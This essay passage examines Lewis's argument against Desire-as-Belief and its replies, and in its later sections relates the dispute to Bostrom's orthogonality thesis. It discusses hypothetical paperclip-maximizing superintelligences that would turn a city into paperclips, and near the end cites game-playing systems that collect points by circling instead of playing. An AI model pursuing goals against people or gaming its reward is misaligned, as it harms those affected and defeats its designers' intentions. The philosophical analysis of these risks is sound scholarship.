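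Your credence in Å is 2/3. Conditionalizing gives A a value of only 1/2, but imaging gives it 2/3, because imaging also counts the worlds where Meane is turned down as evidence of how good the appointment would have been. If you later learn that Meane did get the job, the value of A and your credence in Å both fall to 1/2, so the equation still holds. Å is the same proposition throughout, and it has the natural meaning that things would be good if Meane got the job. An anti-Humean who accepts imaging therefore doesn't need Hájek and Pettit's loophole.

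We should conditionalize when we receive new information, and use imaging to work out what would happen if something were true. Collins doesn't suggest that we should learn by imaging.

Lewis, who kept causal decision theory for questions of choice, had an answer to this. Suppose an action would serve your ends but would also be evidence that you are destined for some dreadful misfortune. Lewis thought you should do it, since your destiny is outside your control, but that you wouldn't desire to, because "you want good news, not bad".

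Williams gives a case that supports Lewis. You wake up the day after facing Newcomb's problem and can't remember what you chose. If you care only about money, you will probably hope that you took one box, even if you think taking two was rational. But Williams also finds it odd to say that you want something, all things considered, and can easily bring it about, yet it is rational to bring about the opposite. Collins doubts that the ordinary idea of desire settles the matter, since intelligent people who share that idea disagree about Newcomb's problem.

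But in Lewis's defence of Hume, anything that can move a person to act is a desire, and the hope of good news isn't what moves you to act in his case of the dreadful misfortune. A theory of motivation therefore seems to need the causal measure more than the one Lewis used.

Williams mainly objects that most versions of causal decision theory don't block the proof. On one version, agents average over hypotheses about what causally depends on what. If an agent is certain which hypothesis is true, causal value is the same as V, and Lewis's proof still applies. Another version takes its weights from objective chances. For an agent who knows the chances, Desire-as-Belief then implies that the chance of Å given A equals the chance of Å, and moving to the chances given "A or Å" breaks this equality just as it did for credences.

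The version that uses imaging blocks the proof, but Williams thinks it leads to bad decisions. Suppose the devil offers you one sweet if you decline to play a game and two if you play. If you play, he flips a fair coin a billion times, and you go to hell if it lands heads every time. Lewis and Williams have both defended theories on which it is true that the coin wouldn't land heads every time. If so, imaging gives hell no weight, and you should play for the extra sweet. But if you weight the outcomes by their chances, playing is a terrible idea when hell is bad enough.

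Collins could reject those theories of what would happen if the coin were flipped. But Williams expects similar cases wherever imaging departs from the known chances, and if imaging always matches the chances, the impossibility results apply again.

### Rejecting Invariance

Other critics reject Invariance even for V, the measure that Lewis used. Lewis defended Invariance in 1988 by arguing that a complete world already settles what is good in it, so learning something never changes a world's value. He imagines a world where pain is the only good and we are all about to suffer excruciating pain forever. He says he has to value this case highly, because pain is good in it. His actual opinion that pain is not good makes him give the case almost no credence, but it doesn't affect the value he gives it.

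Bradley and List reply by treating a world as a pair, with one part covering all the non-evaluative facts and the other covering what is good. Suppose that an agent's credences about the two parts are independent, that A is purely factual and that Å is purely evaluative. Then C(Å given A) equals C(Å), however many facts the agent learns, and Desire-as-Belief and Invariance can both hold. Lewis's "A or Å" no longer causes trouble, because it isn't purely factual.

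But this means learning facts can never change your mind about what is good. You could find out that Meane had faked every reference and still be exactly as confident that hiring Meane would be good. Bradley and List think the thesis is least objectionable when A is a complete description of the facts, which leaves no further facts to learn.

They think we should give up Invariance where facts and values are correlated, which would make Lewis's argument "valid only in cases in which it is unsound". They support this with the example of a decathlon. If you are bad at sprinting but good at the high jump, you will prefer worlds where the standards of athleticism favour high-jumpers. If you then learn that you will do well in the sprint, you might prefer worlds where the standards favour sprinters. Lewis has a good answer. A complete world includes both your results and the standards. Both before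 and after the news, you prefer worlds where the two match, and the news changes only which of those worlds you expect.

Bradley and Stefánsson object to a different part of Lewis's argument. For a world to settle its own value, it must include a claim about how good that world is, and they see no reason for an anti-Humean to accept such claims. Someone can believe that it would be good if it rained tomorrow without having a view on whether it would be good for that to be good.

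Bradley and Stefánsson also argue that Invariance conflicts with Jeffrey's decision theory, on which Lewis relied. Jeffrey gives a tautology a constant value, usually 0, because learning that it is true is no news. When you become certain of A, it is no longer news either, so its value must become 0 as well. They compare this with Socrates' claim in the *Symposium* that people desire only what they don't already have.

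An example shows how this differs from Lewis's approach. Suppose that either Meane or Neiss will get the job, and that each outcome is a single world. Lewis and Collins hold the values of worlds fixed, so Meane's appointment is worth, say, 0.7 and Neiss's 0.3, whatever you believe. Each outcome's value on Jeffrey's scale is its fixed value minus the average of the two fixed values, weighted by your credences.

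| Credence that Meane gets the job | Average value | Meane's appointment on Jeffrey's scale | Neiss's appointment on Jeffrey's scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.20 | −0.20 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.04 | −0.36 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0 | −0.40 |

On the fixed scale, Meane's appointment is worth 0.7 in every row, so Invariance holds. On Jeffrey's scale, its value falls to 0 as you become certain of it, so Invariance fails. Meane's appointment is better by the same amount on both scales. Bradley and Stefánsson find Jeffrey's numbers intuitive, because if you are almost sure that you will survive the day, you won't be excited to hear that you will, but you would be devastated to hear that you won't.

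Jeffrey did not consistently agree with them. Stefánsson (2014), in *Desires, beliefs and conditional desirability*, notes that both Jeffrey and the decision theorist James Joyce accept Invariance, or something that implies it, in their books.

Rejecting Invariance also seems unlikely to help Lewis's original opponent. On Jeffrey's scale, everything you are certain of has the same value. Desire-as-Belief would then require you to be equally confident that each of those things is good. If you knew that a war had ended and that a friend had died, you would have to be equally confident that the peace was good and that the death was good. Bradley and Stefánsson reply to such worries that only the numbers change, while the order of worlds from better to worse can stay the same. This reply is reasonable for degrees of goodness measured from a moving zero, but it doesn't help with a plain belief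 that something is good.

### Does goodness have to be indexical?

Bradley and Stefánsson accept Desire-as-Expectation, but their rejection of Invariance creates a problem for it. When you learn A, V(A) moves to 0 on Jeffrey's scale. But the other side of Broome's equation contains only credences given A, which don't change when you learn A. So it seems the equation can't hold both before and after.

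Their solution is to let the propositions Gᵢ change. The world where Meane gets the job is good to degree 0.2 in the first row of the table and to degree 0 in the last. "The world is good to degree 0.2" therefore picks out different worlds before and after you learn the result. Bradley and Stefánsson take this to support Hájek and Pettit's suggestion that goodness is indexical. They go further than Hájek and Pettit, because they think Jeffrey's theory would be inconsistent if goodness were not indexical.

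This supports Hájek and Pettit less than it might seem to. In the example, the content changes only because the zero point moves, much as a day can stop being "warmer than average" because the average rises. An objective good could still fix which worlds are better than others. Moore's subjectivism and Dreier's relativism make the much stronger claim that what counts as good depends on a person's approval or standards. Anyone who keeps the values of worlds fixed, as Lewis did, also avoids the problem that the changing propositions were meant to solve.

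A few years before Hájek and Pettit, Piller proposed a view closer to theirs. Suppose you are certain that Agatha's death would be good to degree 2/3, and then learn that there is a recession. You should now be certain that her death would be good to degree 0. Oddie took cases like this to show that beliefs about goodness don't change by conditionalization, since conditionalizing never lowers a credence of 1. Piller replied that degrees of goodness are expectations, which depend on your evidence. Your earlier belief was about an expectation you no longer have, and your new belief is about a different one.

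### Ann and Bob

Bradley and Stefánsson think that Hájek and Pettit's own thesis fails for a different reason. Suppose your friends Ann and Bob have fallen overboard and are drowning. You are almost certain that it would be good for Ann to be saved, and just as certain about Bob. You also think it about twice as desirable for both to be saved as for only one. If desire equals credence in goodness, your desire for Ann to be saved is close to 1, so your credence that it would be good for both to be saved would have to be close to 2, which is impossible because credences cannot exceed 1.

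Desire-as-Belief gives 0 to what is certainly bad and 1 to what is certainly good. This answers the possible objection that "twice as desirable" means nothing until we choose a zero point. Saving both friends is twice as desirable as saving Ann if you are indifferent between saving Ann for certain and a coin toss that saves both on heads and neither on tails.

A defender could insist that your desire for Ann to be saved is at most 1/2. You could then be no more confident that saving her would be good than that a fair coin will land heads. With six friends in the water, your credence that saving any particular one would be good could be no higher than 1/6. Or the defender could say that saving both is only slightly better than saving one. If your desire is 0.90 for saving Ann and 0.95 for saving both, saving Bob as well adds less than 6 per cent, but most people who had just saved Ann would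 still risk a lot for Bob. Bradley and Stefánsson point out that the same case counts against the causal versions of Desire-as-Belief, because the consequences of saving both friends are also about twice as good.

They conclude that the case also refutes Indexical Desire-as-Belief, since it has only two levels of goodness. Strictly, the case doesn't refute the equation itself. If your credences are fine-grained enough, you have credence 1/2 in some proposition, and Hájek and Pettit's thesis allows that proposition to be the Å for saving Ann. But it can't be the proposition that saving Ann would be good, because you are almost certain of that. So we can keep the equation only if we stop interpreting Å as the proposition that A would be good, and that interpretation is what made the equation interesting.

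Hájek and Pettit could avoid this by allowing degrees of goodness. If Åᵢ is the proposition that A is good to degree i, the revised thesis is:

V(A) = the sum, over every degree i, of i × C(Åᵢ).

You can now be almost certain that saving Ann would be good to degree 0.5 and that saving both would be good to degree 1, and your desires will match. Bradley and Stefánsson argue that this thesis is compatible with Desire-as-Expectation as long as the propositions Åᵢ can change when the agent learns something. Lewis's 1976 result applies only to fixed propositions, so it doesn't rule this out.

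The revised thesis may still be too weak to support anti-Humeanism. Piller considers the objection that if "A is good to degree i" means that the agent's own expected value for A is i, the thesis requires only that people who are certain how much they want something want it that much. A Humean can accept this. Piller answers that objective value would also depend on probabilities, as when a lottery ticket becomes more valuable once it has been declared the winner. An anti-Humean can therefore use the same equation to say that desires should follow objective value. But they would need a separate argument that there is such a value and that rational people must want what they believe to have it.

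## What the dispute implies for the orthogonality thesis

If every rational agent must want what it believes to be objectively good, a sufficiently intelligent machine might work out what is good and then want it, whatever its designers intended. The orthogonality thesis, which says that intelligence and final goals can vary independently, gives us reason to doubt this. Bostrom (2012) argues for the thesis in *The Superintelligent Will*. By "intelligence" he means roughly "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and his examples include counting the grains of sand on Boracay and making as many paperclips as possible.

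Bostrom allows some exceptions. A very simple system may be unable to have complicated goals, and a mind that urgently wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long. His thesis also covers only which agents are possible, not which are likely or easy to build.

### Bostrom's use of Hume

Bostrom considers the objection that enough intelligence would bring certain beliefs, such as beliefs about what is good to do, and that these beliefs would necessarily produce matching motives. According to the Humean theory of motivation, beliefs never motivate anyone without a desire, which would block this objection. In a footnote, Bostrom lists three attempts to defend the theory: a 1987 paper by Michael Smith, Lewis's 1988 paper, and a 2009 paper by Neil Sinhababu.

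But he adds that the orthogonality thesis does not presuppose the Humean theory, and describes three ways it could be true even if some beliefs do motivate by themselves:

- An agent could have other desires strong enough to override those motives. A machine might be slightly reluctant to harm people because it believes that harming them is wrong, but want paperclips much more.
- An agent could become extremely intelligent without ever acquiring the beliefs that motivate.
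- Someone could build a system so alien that nothing in it corresponds to beliefs or desires, but which still pursues its goal very effectively. Lewis's proof wouldn't apply to such a system, since it is about agents with credences and values.

Bostrom also distinguishes intelligence from rationality, using an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man cares about his future pains in the normal way, except that he never cares about pains on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony on a future Tuesday over the mildest pain on any other day. Parfit thinks this is irrational. Bostrom doesn't need to decide whether it is, because the man could still be superb at planning. Similarly, even if every fully rational agent would understand the moral facts and act on them, a machine could be excellent at achieving its goals without being fully rational.

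### Critics who think that moral truths motivate

Many critics of the thesis start from moral realism, the view that there are objective moral truths. An online essay, *If Moral Realism is true, then the Orthogonality Thesis is false*, argues that more intelligent agents tend to have more true beliefs, including moral ones, and that moral beliefs constrain final goals. It concludes that superintelligent agents are very likely to be moral. Bostrom could accept this, since an immoral superintelligent agent could be unlikely but still possible. The essay argues against Armstrong's version of the thesis in *General Purpose Intelligence*, which holds that high intelligence constrains an agent's goals very little.

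Olle Häggström gave an argument in 2018 for the stronger conclusion that a superintelligence would necessarily be moral. Dung (2024), in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, reconstructs it with three premises: that there are objective moral truths, that we can know them, and that anyone who sincerely judges that they morally ought to do something has some motivation to do it. The last premise is a strong form of internalism. If all three are true, a superintelligence would know what morality requires and be motivated to do it.

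Dung points out that these premises are fairly popular. In a 2020 survey of philosophers, 65 per cent of metaethicists accepted or leaned towards moral realism. 41 per cent accepted or leaned towards internalism, and 45 per cent towards externalism, which denies that moral judgement and motivation are necessarily linked. But he thinks realists are more likely than others to be externalists, so we can't infer from these figures that many people accept the whole argument.

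His main reply is that internalism only limits what counts as a moral judgement. A professor of ethics might give excellent moral advice but feel no inclination to follow it. Internalists usually accept that such a person could exist, but they deny that the professor sincerely judges that anyone ought to do anything. Similarly, a superintelligence might say "killing is wrong" and then turn everyone into paperclips. Internalism is compatible with the existence of such a system and implies only that it didn't sincerely judge killing to be wrong, which Dung remarks is "not comforting".

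A critic could answer that a machine without genuine moral judgements would lack some knowledge, and so would not be superintelligent. But to predict what people will do, the machine only has to know what they believe is right and how they act on those beliefs, and it can know this without a view of its own about what is right. The missing knowledge would therefore take little away from the skills that Bostrom counts as intelligence.

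Many internalists also hold weaker views than the one Dung grants for the sake of argument. They think moral judgements motivate people who are psychologically normal or practically rational, or that other motives can defeat the moral one. A paperclip-maximizing machine might not be psychologically normal or practically rational, or its desire for paperclips might outweigh its moral motive.

Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon argue that if humans can reconsider whether their goals are sensible, a superintelligence could too. Dung replies that it might be able to but have no reason to, since giving up its goal would usually mean fewer paperclips. The third defence of Hume in Bostrom's footnote, Sinhababu's *The Humean Theory of Motivation Reformulated and Defended* (2009), supports this reply. Sinhababu argues that reasoning can change a desire only if it starts from a desire. If he is right,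 a machine that wants only paperclips can't reason its way from moral truths alone to caring about people. This answers the critics much more directly than Lewis's proof does.

*Against Coercion* (2026) predicts that if moral realism is true and a future AI is a genuine moral agent, it will adopt the objective values whether or not its designers want it to. But the paper also says that moral agents can break moral rules, and that we can praise or blame them only because they can. So we need a further reason to expect a genuine moral agent to act morally.

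*Meta-ethics and AI* (2026) argues that externalists can accept that an AI might commit itself to a course of action because of its moral judgements, even though those judgements don't motivate it by themselves. So a machine could be moral even if externalism is true. But its motivation would have to come from somewhere else, such as a goal its designers gave it, and a machine with a different goal might make the same judgements and ignore them.

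*Emergent morality in AI weakens the orthogonality thesis*, a forum post responding to a 2025 work by Eliezer Yudkowsky and colleagues, grants that the Humean argument seems strong for final goals. But it questions whether the argument is as strong for how an agent pursues those goals. This could matter a great deal for safety, but Bostrom's thesis is only about final goals.

### How much Lewis's proof supports the thesis

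Bostrom doesn't explain what Lewis's proof contributes to the case for orthogonality. Armstrong deliberately avoids metaethics, and Dung discusses internalism without bringing in the proof. The argument below is therefore an inference from the papers on desire as belief, and neither Bostrom nor his critics make it.

Campbell's two Humean claims are that beliefs don't settle desires and that rational agents with the same evidence and starting credences can still want different things. He calls someone who denies only the first claim a weak anti-Humean, and someone who denies both a strong anti-Humean.

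Weak anti-Humeanism doesn't threaten orthogonality. Suppose two machines have the same credences. One wants each thing to the degree that it believes the thing will relieve suffering, and the other to the degree that it believes the thing will produce paperclips. Each machine's beliefs determine its desires, but the machines want different things, and no further evidence would bring their goals together.

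To refute orthogonality, a critic has to be a strong anti-Humean. Desire by Necessity, on which every rational agent values things by the same objective good, would be strong enough. Suppose a machine is considering turning a city into paperclips, and its credence that doing so would have a good outcome is 0.001. If the machine is rational, it can value doing so at only 0.001, however it was built. Lewis's proof does not refute this view, and Campbell notes that Lewis called it a "comparatively simple and unproblematic version" of anti-Humeanism.

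Lewis's proof rules out Desire-as-Belief, which would have helped the critic. If Å is the same proposition for everybody, as Hájek and Pettit read Lewis, Desire-as-Belief implies that rational agents with the same credences have the same desires. But a critic who already believes in a single objective good can switch to Desire by Necessity without giving up much. *A triviality result for the “Desire by Necessity” thesis* presents a bigger problem for them, though not a decisive one.

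Lewis's proof supports orthogonality less than a reader of Bostrom's footnote might think. Bostrom made no mistake, since he cites Lewis's paper only as a defence of the Humean theory, and Lewis claimed to defend that theory against only one sort of opponent.

Even granting Desire by Necessity, the critic hasn't yet shown that intelligent machines would be moral. Campbell's second claim is about agents who start with the same credences. If we allow agents to be uncertain about what is good, a machine with strange starting credences could remain confident that a world full of paperclips is good. It would then want paperclips and still satisfy Desire by Necessity. The critic also has to show that intelligence corrects moral errors, and Lewis's proof has no bearing on that.

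*A testable approach to AI value alignment*, another forum post, suggests how this might happen. If we had aligned a superintelligence with common values in the 1800s, it might have permitted slavery. But if its goal had referred to a property that agents can discover, reasoning and evidence could have led it to better values. This is plausible for agents who already want whatever is good. But agents can also discover whether something is a paperclip, and that knowledge would only make a machine that wants paperclips better at producing them.

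### Paperclips that are "good" in the machine's own sense

Hájek and Pettit's thesis, Indexical Desire-as-Belief, lets the proposition Å depend on the agent's own credences and values. Suppose that, as in Dreier's relativism, the machine uses "good" to mean "in accord with my standards", and that its only standard is the number of paperclips. The machine is certain that turning the city into paperclips accords with this standard, and it wants to do so to degree 1. Its desire equals its credence that doing so would be good, as the thesis requires, but this makes the machine no less dangerous to the city.

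We also couldn't count on changing the machine's mind by arguing with it. Hájek and Pettit's answer to the problem of disagreement relies on speakers having similar minds, and we couldn't reasonably assume that the machine's mind is similar to ours.

One theory that Hájek and Pettit survey would help the critic more. The consequentialist account of "right" implies that agents with the same credences and options would agree about what is right if the same things are good for everyone. If these agents also wanted to do what they believed was right, they would want the same thing. Hájek and Pettit say an indexical theory could even be objectivist.

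| Thesis | Must rational agents with the same credences want the same things? | Does Lewis's proof refute it? |
|---|---|---|
| Desire-as-Belief, with one Å for everyone | Yes | Yes |
| Desire-as-Belief, with a separate fixed Å for each agent | No | Yes |
| Desire by Necessity | Yes | No |
| Indexical Desire-as-Belief, where "good" means "accords with my standards" | No | No |
| Indexical Desire-as-Belief, where "right" depends on the agent's credences and a shared good | Yes | No |

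But in the last row, agents agree because they share a good, and Hájek and Pettit's loophole gives us no reason to think that such a good exists or that every rational agent must care about it. Their definition of consequentialism allows the good to be as parochial as the prosperity of a particular country, and nothing in the formal theory prevents it from being the number of paperclips. Their reply therefore gives a critic of orthogonality little help.

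### What rationality requires and what is possible

Even if Lewis's proof had failed and Desire-as-Belief were true, Bostrom's thesis could still be true. Bradley and Stefánsson read Desire-as-Belief as only a requirement of rationality. On that reading, someone who believes that it would be good to help an old lady across the street but has no desire to do so is irrational, but could still exist. This is why they think a Humean such as Michael Smith can accept the requirement. Bostrom's footnote cites both Smith and Lewis as defenders of Hume, but if Bradley and Stefánsson are right, Smith can accept the kind of thesis that Lewis set out to refute.

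This fits Bostrom's distinction between intelligence and rationality. A machine that believed human survival was good but wanted only paperclips would violate the requirement, but might still be better than any human at planning. Lewis would see less of a gap here, because he thought rational relations partly define mental states. On his view, we might have to say that the machine doesn't really believe human survival is good. But as with Dung's professor of ethics, the machine would behave the same way however we described it.

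*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) objects that classical decision theory assumes that an agent's knowledge is independent of its values. If so, a proof within decision theory may seem to beg the question in favour of orthogonality. The theory allows an agent to assign any values to complete worlds, including higher values to worlds with more paperclips. But it doesn't imply that these values are reasonable, and anyone who thinks they aren't can add Desire by Necessity as a requirement without contradicting the theory. So decision theory alone can't settle whether a fully rational agent could want only paperclips.

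Armstrong and Dung support orthogonality more directly by considering how people could build such agents. Armstrong argues that if no efficient agent could have a certain goal, then even a highly motivated human society with huge resources and a million years would fail to design an efficient agent with that goal. He finds this extraordinarily hard to believe. A critic could reply that the society would only succeed in building something irrational, but this would concede that it could be built, which is what Bostrom needs.

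Dung's evidence comes from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to maximize a reward that its designers specify. Designers can train a system to excel at maximizing almost any reward, including pointless ones. Some systems that play video games have learned to collect points by moving in circles forever instead of playing the game as intended. Dung leaves open whether a system could learn to solve a wide range of complex real-world tasks whatever reward it was trained on. If it couldn't, intelligence would limit an agent's goals, but for reasons unrelated to whether moral beliefs motivate.
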